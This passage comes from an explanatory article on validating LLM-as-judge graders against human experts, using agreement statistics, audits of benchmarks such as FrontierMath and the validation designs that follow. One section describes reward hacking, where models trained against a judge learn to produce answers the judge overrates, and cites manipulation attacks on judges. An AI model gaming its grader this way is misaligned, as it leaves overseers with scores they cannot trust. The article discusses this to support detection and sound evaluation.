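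Another RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), recommends using LLM judges to replace or assist non-expert graders in large evaluations because the judges are comparably accurate and cost less. The two reports are compatible because comparable accuracy on ordinary answers does not show that a judge's scores will stay accurate when the answers change, and non-experts are easier to match than experts.

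Deliberate attacks do more damage. Nagl's review concludes that no rubric-based judge is yet robust to manipulation and cites a study in which attacks on such judges succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. It also cites evidence that judges resist some attacks better when comparing two answers than when scoring each separately. A judge that comes within one point of experts on 95% of ordinary answers could therefore disagree with them on most answers written to exploit its weaknesses.

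### Training a model against a judge

Developers also use judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Repeating this many times applies much stronger pressure than choosing the best of a few answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score for an answer $y$ as

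$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias on that answer and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,E[B(y)] > 0.$$

Training can increase the average of $B$ only if $B$ differs between answers. The model can then learn to write more of the answers that the judge overrates. This average is the judge's signed bias on the model's current answers, so a signed bias measured before training may not hold afterward.

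*Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects the change by having both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score new answers every 20 training steps. A fixed bias in either judge only moves its score curve up or down, so a widening gap between the curves indicates reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three leading models from different companies as the reference and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is.

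In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against LLM judges eventually received almost the highest possible scores from them. A stronger judge's scores showed severe reward hacking when the training judges did not reason before scoring. When the training judges did reason first, the stronger judge's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. These models may have learned to write better answers, or a kind of answer that both judges overrate. Expert scores would help to show which happened.

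A judge can also stop distinguishing between answers. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a small LLM judge gave the top score to 573 of 600 answers sampled during training. Such scores give almost no guidance on which answers to encourage, even if the judge separated good answers from bad ones well before training.

Testing on new questions doesn't solve the problem if the same judge scores them. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge's scores rose on held-out questions as well as training questions. This is evidence against memorisation, but a model that had learned to exploit the judge would also score well on new questions. The paper acknowledges that it does not yet measure agreement with humans.

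### Why a stronger judge cannot replace the experts

A stronger judge may share the training judge's mistakes. Suppose each judge's bias has a shared part, $B_s$, and a part of its own, $B_1$ or $B_2$. Apart from noise, the gap between their scores is

$$(r_{\text{true}} + B_s + B_1) - (r_{\text{true}} + B_s + B_2) = B_1 - B_2.$$

The shared bias $B_s$ cancels out of the gap between the two judges' scores. If training raises $B_s$ by one point and leaves the other terms unchanged, both scores rise by one point although quality has not changed, and the gap stays the same.

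Language-model judges often seem to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several judges with human labels from seven benchmarks. On criteria with ordered scores, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, and more expensive models repeated the errors of cheaper models from the same companies. A stable gap between two judges is therefore only weak evidence that reward hacking has not happened, although a widening gap is good evidence that it has.

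Using several judges during training can still help, depending on how their scores are combined. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that training on the plain average of several judges' scores did no better than training on the best single judge. They did better than with any single judge on two benchmarks, in health and science, when they gave more weight to confident judges and ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. Ignoring those answers keeps a model from learning from mistakes that only some judges make, but not from mistakes they all make.

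Agreement does not always fall sharply after training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used an LLM judge to score harmful behaviour in 11 models that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. Its three authors rated 150 of the models' responses without knowing which model had produced them or how the judge had scored them. Leaving out one author at a time, they compared that author's ratings and the judge's with the mean of the other two authors' ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for the left-out author.

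This comparison is a fair test of the judge and uses responses from trained models, as a retest should. But a separate judge supplied the models' training rewards, so the result doesn't show that a judge stays accurate when a model is trained against it. Keeping the evaluation judge out of training may be one reason it stayed accurate.

### Experts can be misled too

Defenders of LLM judges can reply that human graders have weaknesses too. Nagl cites studies in which grades rose with an answer's length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and others in which graders moved their grades toward one they had already seen. It would be unreasonable to reject an LLM judge for failing on answers that would also mislead most experts.

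Whether a judge is easier to mislead than an expert can only be settled by testing both on the same hostile answers. Suppose two experts are within one point of each other on 92% of ordinary answers, and the judge does equally well with each of them. On answers written to gain undeserved marks, the experts' agreement falls to 85% and the judge's agreement with them to 60%. The experts have lost seven percentage points and the judge 32, so the claim that it matches an expert holds only for ordinary answers. If the experts had also fallen to 60%, the claim would survive, though neither set of scores would be safe to use. (If an answer misleads every expert and the judge in the same way, agreement stays high and this test won't reveal the problem.)

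A judge's weaknesses can matter more than an expert's, even if the two are equally easy to mislead. An answer that misleads one expert may not mislead another, because experts have different weaknesses, whereas a single judge has the same weaknesses for every candidate it grades. A model in training can also receive far more scores from a judge than any expert could provide, which gives it many more chances to find a weakness.

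An evaluator who uses a judge in training should therefore have experts score answers from before and after training. The experts should see the two batches mixed and unlabeled, so that a change in their strictness is not mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose the judge's average rises from 3.4 to 4.6 while the experts' rises from 3.3 to 3.6. Only 0.3 of the judge's 1.2-point gain is improvement by the experts' standard, and the judge's signed bias has grown from 0.1 to 1.0.

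Adjacent agreement could miss this change completely, but signed bias would show it without a very large sample. If the gaps between the judge's and experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 100 answers from each stage would give a 95% interval of about ±0.22 points around the 0.9-point increase in bias.

When a judge selects answers instead of training a model, the experts should score both the answers it selects and a random sample. A retest covers only the version of the judge tested. Nagl cites evidence that model updates have changed judges' severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000.

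## Work the experts cannot judge correctly

Experts and a language-model judge can make the same mistake even when nobody is trying to mislead them, because some work is too difficult for any of them to assess. Suppose two mathematicians and the judge score 100 proofs from 1 to 6. The 80 sound proofs deserve a 6, and the 20 with a serious flaw deserve a 2. All three raters score the sound proofs and the same five flawed ones correctly, but they miss the flaw in the other 15 and give those a 6. Every pair of raters then has 100% agreement, although each rater scored 15 proofs four points too high.

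A judge that found all 20 flaws would differ from each mathematician by four points on those 15 proofs. The table compares these two judges with one that gives every proof a 6.

| Judge | Adjacent agreement with an expert | QWK | Signed bias | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the same 15 flaws | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 5 of 20 |
| Gives every proof a 6 | 95% | 0 | +0.2 | 0 of 20 |
| Finds every flaw | 85% | 0.35 | −0.6 | 20 of 20 |

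The only accurate judge has the lowest adjacent agreement with the experts, lower even than a judge that scores the proofs without reading them. The accurate judge's signed bias is about 0.69 standard deviations of the experts' scores, more than four times the usual limit of 0.15. PRMSE would not fix this, because it compares the judge with the expert true score, which is also wrong on these 15 proofs.

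For verdicts of "sound" or "flawed", a short formula shows how far agreement supports accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of items on which the expert is right, $g$ the share on which the judge agrees with the expert, and $x$ the share on which the expert is wrong and the judge disagrees. The judge is right when it agrees with a correct expert or disagrees with a mistaken one, so its accuracy is

$$b = a - (1 - g - x) + x = a + g - 1 + 2x.$$

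The mathematicians are right on 85% of the proofs, so a judge that always agrees with them is too. A judge that agrees with them on 85% of the proofs could be right on anything from 70%, if it disagrees only where they are right, to 100%, if it disagrees only where they are wrong. A study of agreement measures $g$ but not $a$ or $x$.

### Answer keys that passed expert review

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how many errors expert review can miss. Specialists wrote the problems, and other mathematicians checked each one. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said that the problems he had looked at were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them.

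In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

The two estimates of the error rate are not fully comparable, because FrontierMath gained problems after the 2024 review and the 42% may include errors that did not affect the answer. But even one-third is more than six times the original estimate, so the second reviewers probably approved many faulty problems. Their agreement with the first reviewers was weak evidence that the problems were correct.

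FrontierMath uses a program to compare a model's answer with the stored one. If a third of the stored answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only about 67%, and a model that shared some of the problem-writers' mistakes could score higher. In both cases, the program would match the experts' verdicts perfectly.

Physics tests seem to have penalised correct answers in this way. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of 152 apparent failures by language models on three public benchmarks. The auditors attributed 148 to mistakes in the benchmark or its grader and four to the models. After they excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because an audit of apparent failures cannot find wrong answers that a grader accepted.

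### Signs that experts are out of their depth

An evaluator can look for signs that experts are struggling to judge the work even without knowing which scores are right. One sign is that the experts agree with each other little more often than they would by chance. Ambiguous criteria or differences in taste can also lower agreement, as the Thai examiners' scores showed, so low agreement is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish the cause.

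In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge with experts on a task of this kind. An automated system had developed 40 ideas for research on language models, run small experiments and written reports. The judge, GPT-5.5, chose the better of two reports. To test it, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and assigned five of them to each of ten pairs of reports.

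The judge agreed with an individual expert on 68% of the choices, with a 95% interval from 54% to 80%. Two experts agreed with each other on 58%, and coin tosses would give 50%. The judge also matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, and Artiles and colleagues conclude that it follows the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does. But the judge's advantage could be chance, because the interval for the 68% includes 58%.

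The low agreement among the experts is the larger problem. If all 50 of their judgments had been coin tosses, agreement of 58% or more would have occurred about 9% of the time. The published percentages also imply that the five experts were unanimous on at most three of the ten pairs.

Even if the experts were not guessing, their agreement cannot show whether they usually chose the better report. Suppose each expert independently chooses the better report with probability $p$. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

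$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This equals 58% whether $p$ is 0.70 or 0.30. In either case, a judge that always chose the report most experts favour would agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 68%. GPT-5.5 may therefore be very good at predicting which reports experts prefer, but the data do not show whether those reports are better.

Researchers have also drawn the opposite conclusion from the same agreement rate. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers in their own fields. The experts agreed with LLM judges on 68% of choices in dietetics and 64% in mental health, and the study concludes that human experts should remain part of such evaluations. Neither conclusion follows from the 68% alone, because it does not show who was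 right when an expert and the judge disagreed.

Planted errors give more direct evidence of whether experts can find flaws. The evaluator takes work that specialists have checked thoroughly, inserts a serious mistake into some copies and mixes them with sound ones. If two experts who agreed on 95% of ordinary proofs each independently notice half of the planted errors, they will agree on only 50% of the altered proofs. In that case, their earlier agreement came largely from proofs that did not test their ability to find flaws.

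The evaluator has to measure how many errors the experts find as well as how often they agree. By the formula above, experts who each notice 10% of the errors agree on 82% of the altered proofs, the same rate as experts who each notice 90%. The test also needs enough items to estimate the detection rate precisely, since an expert who finds five of 20 planted errors could have a long-run rate anywhere from 9% to 49%. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than authors' own mistakes, so a good result on them is less informative than a bad one.

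Scores that depend on style are another sign that experts may not be judging the work correctly. An evaluator can give experts a polished answer with a wrong result and a badly written answer with the right one, then see which scores higher. If no experts are available, the evaluator can check how often the experts' existing choices match a rule that always picks the longer report. If this rule had matched the experts on 68% of the research reports, GPT-5.5's 68% agreement would be no evidence that it had assessed the research.

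### How judges fare without the right answer

LLM judges can also lack the knowledge to grade a response correctly. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this in business and finance, where many questions have a definite answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, taking about an hour to create and verify each one. Six language models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, producing 1,200 responses. Three annotators marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure. The professionals who wrote the finance questions annotated the responses to them.

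Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to choose the correct one. As a reference, it received either no answer, its own answer or the human-written answer. The table gives the kappa between the experts and three of the judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
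|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Phi 4 did no better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly. An overall agreement figure would hide this, because it mixes both kinds of question and rises if the test contains more easy ones. These are older models, and current ones can probably answer more of the questions. The problem would then occur on harder questions, where experts are also more likely to make mistakes.

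Giving the judges a correct reference answer largely solved the problem, but a wrong one reduced their agreement with the experts. To test this, people edited the reference answers to include a mistake that changed the result. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa with the experts was 0.69 with the correct human-written reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the altered one. Judges sometimes identified the mistake and overruled the reference, but not often enough to prevent the drop.

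The altered references lowered agreement only because the experts had the correct ones. In ordinary use, the experts and the judge may rely on the same reference, and an error in it could mislead both without lowering their agreement. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplied as references for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

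### What disagreement proves without an answer key

Even when nobody knows the correct answers, raters who disagree cannot all be right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, bases a test on this. The evaluator sets a minimum accuracy for the raters, considers every possible answer key and checks whether any of them would let all the raters meet the minimum. If none would, at least one rater falls short.

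His example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, each with a correct verdict of A, B or a tie. The two raters are GPT-4 and the majority vote of the MT-Bench researchers.

| Rater | A | B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose the evaluator requires both raters to be right on more than two-thirds of the items in each category. GPT-4 answered A only four times, so it can meet this requirement only if the key has at most five As. Similarly, the key can have at most 14 Bs, because the researchers answered B ten times, and at most four ties, because GPT-4 gave only three. These limits add up to 23 items, but the test has 25, so at least one rater fails the requirement whatever the key is.

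The method is sound, but in this example it rules out only accuracies above two-thirds. Corrada-Emmanuel says it would be impossible for both raters to meet any requirement above 46%, but a key with six As, 15 Bs and four ties is consistent with the counts and would allow both to be right on at least two-thirds of every category.

The test does not identify which rater is at fault, and it assumes that a correct answer key exists. A companion paper, Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), suggests treating a doubtful key as one more rater. If two judges pass the test together but fail it once the key is included, either the key or at least one judge is wrong.

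A similar argument works for numbered scores. If two raters are three or more points apart, they cannot both be within one point of the correct score. If this happens on 15% of items, the two raters' rates of errors larger than one point must add up to at least 15%, so at least one rater has a rate of 7.5% or more. In the proofs example, the accurate judge and a mathematician are four points apart on 15 proofs. The evaluator can't tell from the scores who is right, but knows that at least 15 scores are wrong and which proofs to re-examine.

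When all raters agree, the test cannot show whether they are all right or have all made the same mistake, as the mathematicians and the first judge did on the same 15 proofs.

### What can replace expert opinion

Known-answer items have a correct score that does not depend on the raters' opinion. They include work with planted errors and problems with a single provable answer. An evaluator can measure the experts' and the judge's accuracy on these items to find $a$, which an agreement study does not measure. FrontierMath's stored answers were supposed to be known in this sense, so the evaluator needs something stronger than a second opinion to establish the correct answers.

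In mathematics, a formal proof can do this. The author writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to test language models on 68 open problems. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so nobody has to judge whether its argument looks convincing. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored 3%.

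Even with a formal proof, people must still judge whether the Lean statement expresses the intended problem. Google's Formal Conjectures project had supplied statements for 50 of the 68 problems, and Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18. Epoch AI describes these 18 as fairly simple but warns that they may contain errors, since its staff are not Lean experts. Checking a short statement is much easier than checking a long proof, but a mistake in the statement can make a valid proof irrelevant. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is important or well explained, so it could validate only the part of a judge's score that depends on correctness.

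Demand for such checks has grown as language models have begun to produce research mathematics. OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and said that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without them could contain errors. If each manuscript took a specialist one week to check, all 722 would take about 14 years of work.

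If a manuscript comes with a complete Lean proof, the reader mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Otherwise, the reader has to follow the whole argument, and an LLM judge's approval would be good evidence only if the judge had been accurate on proofs of similar difficulty. The start-up Axiom aims to publish journal papers that pair a proof for human readers with a Lean version, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

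In other fields, an experiment can settle whether experts' predictions are right. Ten human raters scored the 40 research ideas for feasibility, from 1 to 5, before the automated system tried them out. They gave the ideas built from random combinations of concepts an average of 3.70 and Gemini's ideas 3.20. All ten of Gemini's ideas led to a finished report, but two of the ten random ones failed because their experiments were not feasible. Two failures are too few to show that the raters were wrong in general, but more ratings could not have provided this kind of evidence. To compare the finished reports, Artiles and colleagues relied on opinion again, this time GPT-5.5's.

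They also used later outcomes. Two models trained only on papers published before 2025 ranked 1,143,135 combinations of three research concepts by how plausible they were and how unlikely existing researchers were to propose them. Ranking by plausibility alone put 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers in the top 10,000, compared with about 21 expected by chance. For combinations that no earlier paper in the data had contained, the figures were 29 and about 12.

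This test needed no raters, but it shows which ideas researchers pursued rather than which were good. Outcomes can also take years, and an evaluator who judges a treatment or an investment by its result has to allow for luck. In mathematics, other researchers may eventually find a mistake in a result by using it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that a disproof one of the company's models found in May has already inspired further work. That is encouraging, but people can also build on a result before anyone notices a mistake in it.

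If none of these methods is available, the evaluator can give experts more time and better tools. The experts might run code, consult sources, try to solve the problem themselves or examine errors that a model has flagged. Epoch corrected FrontierMath by combining an AI-assisted review with a human review.

An answer key can still contain errors after further review. The creators of BIRD, a set of tasks in which a model turns a question into a database query, updated it after a manual review in November 2025. *SALUS* (2026) reports a separate check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from the original set, which found errors in 68. The update had changed 21 of these and left 47 unchanged. BIRD's creators might dispute some of the 47, but database queries are far easier to check than research mathematics, since anyone with the database can run them.

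### Experts can check work they could not produce

Defenders of expert validation can reply that assessing work is often easier than producing it. A mathematician may be able to confirm each step of a proof they would never have found, and an editor who could not repeat a study can notice that the report's conclusion contradicts its data. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average human team solved 19% of a subset of the problems, and that the teams together solved 35%. Some people who failed to solve a problem might still have recognised a mistake in someone else's solution.

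The finance study partly supports this reply. When given the correct answer, GPT-4o and Llama graded well even on questions they had answered wrongly, because they could compare each response with that answer. But much of that success depended on someone else having worked out the answer. These results are for language models, and human experts may be better at checking work they cannot do themselves.

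The value of partial checking depends on where the errors are. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and an expert can check 40 of them, noticing 98% of the errors in those steps. If errors were equally likely in every step, the expert would find 0.80 × 0.98 = 78% of them. If half of all errors were in the ten steps the expert cannot follow, the figure would fall to 49%. Errors probably are more common in difficult steps, because authors find those steps hard too.

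Scoring each criterion separately makes better use of expert ratings. These ratings could validate a judge's scores for clarity, use of sources and the steps experts can check, while known-answer items or formal proofs test its scores for correctness. A single overall score combines all of these, so high agreement on clarity can hide the fact that nobody has checked the hardest step.

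## Designing a validation study for the decision at hand

An evaluator who has expert ratings and known-answer items still has to decide how much error is acceptable. That depends on how people will use the scores, because a one-point error that is harmless in one use can reverse a decision in another.

### What a one-point error costs

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 essays from 1 to 6, and the experts' scores are correct. The judge gives 60% of the essays the correct score, 20% a score one point too high and 20% a score one point too low.

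| Correct score | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 | Judge: 4 | Judge: 5 | Judge: 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 150 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

If the pass mark is 4, the judge fails 60 students who should pass and passes 60 who should fail, even though adjacent agreement is 100%, QWK is 0.87 and the signed bias is zero. Essays that deserve a 3 or a 4 make up 60% of the total, and the judge puts 20% of them on the wrong side of the pass mark, so 12% of the decisions are wrong (0.60 × 0.20).

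With a pass mark of 3 or 5, 9% of the decisions would be wrong, and with a pass mark of 2 or 6, 5% would be. Even when the overall error rate is low, the errors can be serious. If every essay the judge scores 6 wins a prize, the judge awards 60 prizes. Half of them go to essays that deserve a 5, and 20 of the 50 essays that deserve a 6 get nothing.

An expert who made the same errors would also get 12% of the pass-fail decisions wrong, so a judge can match an expert and still be unfit to decide alone. The programme could have experts rescore every essay the judge scores 3 or 4, which would cover all 120 wrong decisions. But that means rescoring 540 essays, and it helps only if the rescoring is more accurate than the judge.

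The same errors matter much less for the average of all 1,000 essays, because scores that are too high mostly cancel those that are too low. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the average would typically be off by about √0.4/√1,000 = 0.02 points. Errors that all went upward, like those of the earlier judge that inflated the scores of 40% of essays, would not cancel.

An error that is the same for every essay doesn't change their ranking, but errors that vary from essay to essay can. Given one essay that deserves a 3 and another that deserves a 4, this judge orders them correctly 72% of the time, ties them 24% and reverses them 4%.

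Scoring errors matter least when the grader is used to give learners feedback. A student who gets a 3 instead of a 4 on a practice essay loses little if the comments identify real weaknesses. But agreement between scores does not test the comments, so experts have to read the comments too.

### Small biases in comparisons between groups

Comparing the average scores of two groups can require accuracy much finer than one point. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters had scored the essays from 1 to 5. The average scores for the four topics ranged only from 3.06 to 3.15, with no significant difference (p = 0.47).

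A panel of six language models then scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the panel's QWK with the raters was 0.66, which researchers often call "substantial agreement". Yet a standard test on the panel's scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). This was mainly because the panel scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high on average and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. Errors of this size would barely affect adjacent agreement.

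Such false findings can still occur at higher agreement. In Arawjo's simulations of biased judges using rating scales, the risk was greatest when QWK was between about 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias is statistically detectable when a judge has little random error, whereas more noise would obscure it.

### When adjacent agreement is good evidence

Adjacent agreement is good evidence for a language-model grader if a one-point error does little harm, the scale is long and experts use all of it, and the validation items resemble those the model will grade.

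Suppose a website scores practice essays from 1 to 10, gives comments and lets students try again. Experts use the ten scores about equally often. On 500 recent essays from the site, the judge is within one point of an expert 95% of the time. Scores unrelated to the expert's would reach about 28%, and giving every essay the same score would reach at most 30%. The 95% therefore shows that the judge can distinguish weak essays from strong ones well enough for practice. The evaluator should still report the signed bias, which adjacent agreement can hide.

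If the website began awarding certificates for scores of 7 or more, the same figure would no longer be enough. Suppose 20% of the judge's scores are one point too high and 20% are one point too low. These errors change the certificate decision only when they raise a 6 or lower a 7. About 20% of essays deserve one of those scores, so about 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of decisions would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the certificate is for.

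### The order of a validation study

A study for a particular use can proceed as follows:

1. Fix the use and the margin. For a pass mark, the margin might be that at most 5% of the judge's decisions may be wrong by the experts' standard. The evaluator should also decide how closely the experts must agree with one another for the results to count.
2. Sample by score level. A preliminary score can help to find enough essays at the extremes and on both sides of the pass mark. The evaluator then weights the results to undo the oversampling.
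3. Collect independent expert scores. At least two experts should score some of the items without seeing each other's scores or the judge's, and the evaluator should keep the original scores even if the experts later discuss them.
4. Report the full table of judge scores against expert scores, as in the example of 1,000 essays, with the signed bias and an interval for each main figure. A matching table for two experts supplies the baseline.
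5. Test the judge on hostile items and known-answer items, and report those results separately, because they do not represent ordinary work.

The margin has to be chosen first because it determines how many items the study needs. If ten of 200 randomly chosen essays receive the wrong decision, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the 95% interval reaches about 9%, so the study is too small to show that the judge meets a 5% margin.

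The full table lets readers check whether the judge suits uses that the evaluator did not plan for. They can read off the number of wrong decisions at any pass mark, see whether the judge avoids the extreme scores and calculate adjacent agreement. Arawjo also recommends reporting the exact model version, prompt and settings, and how the evaluator chose the items for human scoring, recruited the raters and combined their scores.

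### Settling the judge's instructions before the test

The judge's prompt should be final before the evaluator compares the judge with the experts. Otherwise, the evaluator may adjust the prompt to fix disagreements on the validation items, and the judge will look more accurate on those items than it is elsewhere. Arawjo counts even informal changes of this kind as a form of cheating and advises tuning the judge on separate data.

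The choice of instructions can matter a great deal. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev and colleagues compared five grader designs on four sets of expert-graded work. The simplest put the task, the scoring scale and the response into one prompt. Another had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. Two split the grading into parts, one using weighted criteria and the other a list of items to check one by one. The last used DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts, to tune the grader on synthetic answers.

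The table gives GPT-4.1's average error as a percentage of each scale. Dev and colleagues tested the weighted criteria on the first two sets and the list of items on the others.

| Work graded | One prompt | Rewritten rubric | Grading in parts | Tuned by DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| Answers to biology questions | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
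| Attempts to order DNA online | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single prompt as the default. The evidence for this is strongest on harmful requests and DNA orders. On the school essays, three of the designs were about equally accurate. The study's headline result, that the single prompt reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, compares GPT-4.1 and other models with weaker models that also used a single prompt. It therefore measures the benefit of a better model rather than a simpler design.

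Some of the large errors may have occurred because the prompts led the models to give nearly every item the same score. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on harmful requests. With DSPy, four had an error of 18.8% on the DNA orders. Different models are unlikely to make such similar large errors by chance. A full table of judge scores against expert scores would show whether this happened.

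Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with three nonexperts on the essays and three on the biology questions. The model's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though the biology difference could be chance. They still advise developers to test a judge against experts in the subject before using it. They tested models from the time of GPT-4.1, so an evaluator with a newer model should compare the designs again.

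### A Bayesian model of grader effects

After collecting the scores, the evaluator needs to know whether the judge disagrees with the experts because it is consistently harsh or generous, or because its errors are scattered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has developed a statistical model that separates the two. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the model using simulated data.

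The model assumes that each response has a position on a continuous scale that nobody observes. Cutpoints divide this scale into the scores of the rubric, so a response between the third and fourth cutpoints gets a 4. For score $i$, the basic version is

$$\phi_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_i, \qquad \operatorname{logit} P(\text{score}_i \le j) = c_j - \phi_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the position, $c_j$ is the cutpoint between scores $j$ and $j+1$, and $X_i$ is +1 if the judge gave the score and −1 if an expert did. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The difference between the judge and the expert on the unobserved scale is $2\beta_1$.

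Suppose the pass mark is 4, the cutpoint between 3 and 4 is 0.5, $\beta_0$ is 0 and $\beta_1$ is 0.4. An essay's position is then −0.4 for the expert and +0.4 for the judge. The formula gives a 29% chance that the expert passes the essay and a 48% chance that the judge does. The evaluator can use this difference to see how the judge's higher scoring would affect pass rates.

The model is Bayesian, so it starts from stated assumptions about each quantity and uses the data to produce a range of plausible values. The evaluator can set a region of practical equivalence around zero, containing the differences that are too small to matter. If the whole range of plausible values for a difference between the judge and the experts falls inside this region, they are equivalent for practical purposes.

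Dubois and colleagues mention a common choice of region, ±0.18 on the model's scale. A shift of 0.18 would raise a borderline candidate's chance of passing from 50% to about 54%, which might be too much for a licensing examination. The evaluator should choose the region to suit the use and compare it with the full difference, $2\beta_1$, because $\beta_1$ is only half of that difference.

Adding a term for each combination of judge and answer-writing model shows whether a judge favours its own company's models, and adding one for answer length shows whether it rewards long answers. With several graders of each kind, the statistical model can treat the experts' individual severities as draws from one distribution and the judges' as draws from another. This estimates the difference between experts and judges in general, though with only three experts the estimate depends heavily on the starting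 assumptions.

An evaluator can also use the model to find out why agreement is low. In one of the simulated examples, Krippendorff's alpha among the graders was below zero. Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average severity from the model's predictions and recalculated alpha, which rose substantially. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences in severity. An evaluator can correct these by adjusting the scores, but would have needed a better judge if the errors had been scattered.

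The spacing of the cutpoints affects how to interpret adjacent agreement. If two neighbouring cutpoints are far apart, the score between them covers a wide range of quality, so a one-point error can represent a larger difference in quality at some places on the scale than at others.

However, the basic version can miss central compression. In the ten-essay example from the first section, the judge averaged 3.6 and expert A averaged 3.5, so the estimate of $\beta_1$ would be close to zero. To detect the compression, the evaluator could give the judge its own cutpoints. The statistical model also cannot establish whether the expert or the judge is right. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* says that the evaluator has to establish a judge's reliability for the specific task at hand.

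### Correcting averages with a small expert sample

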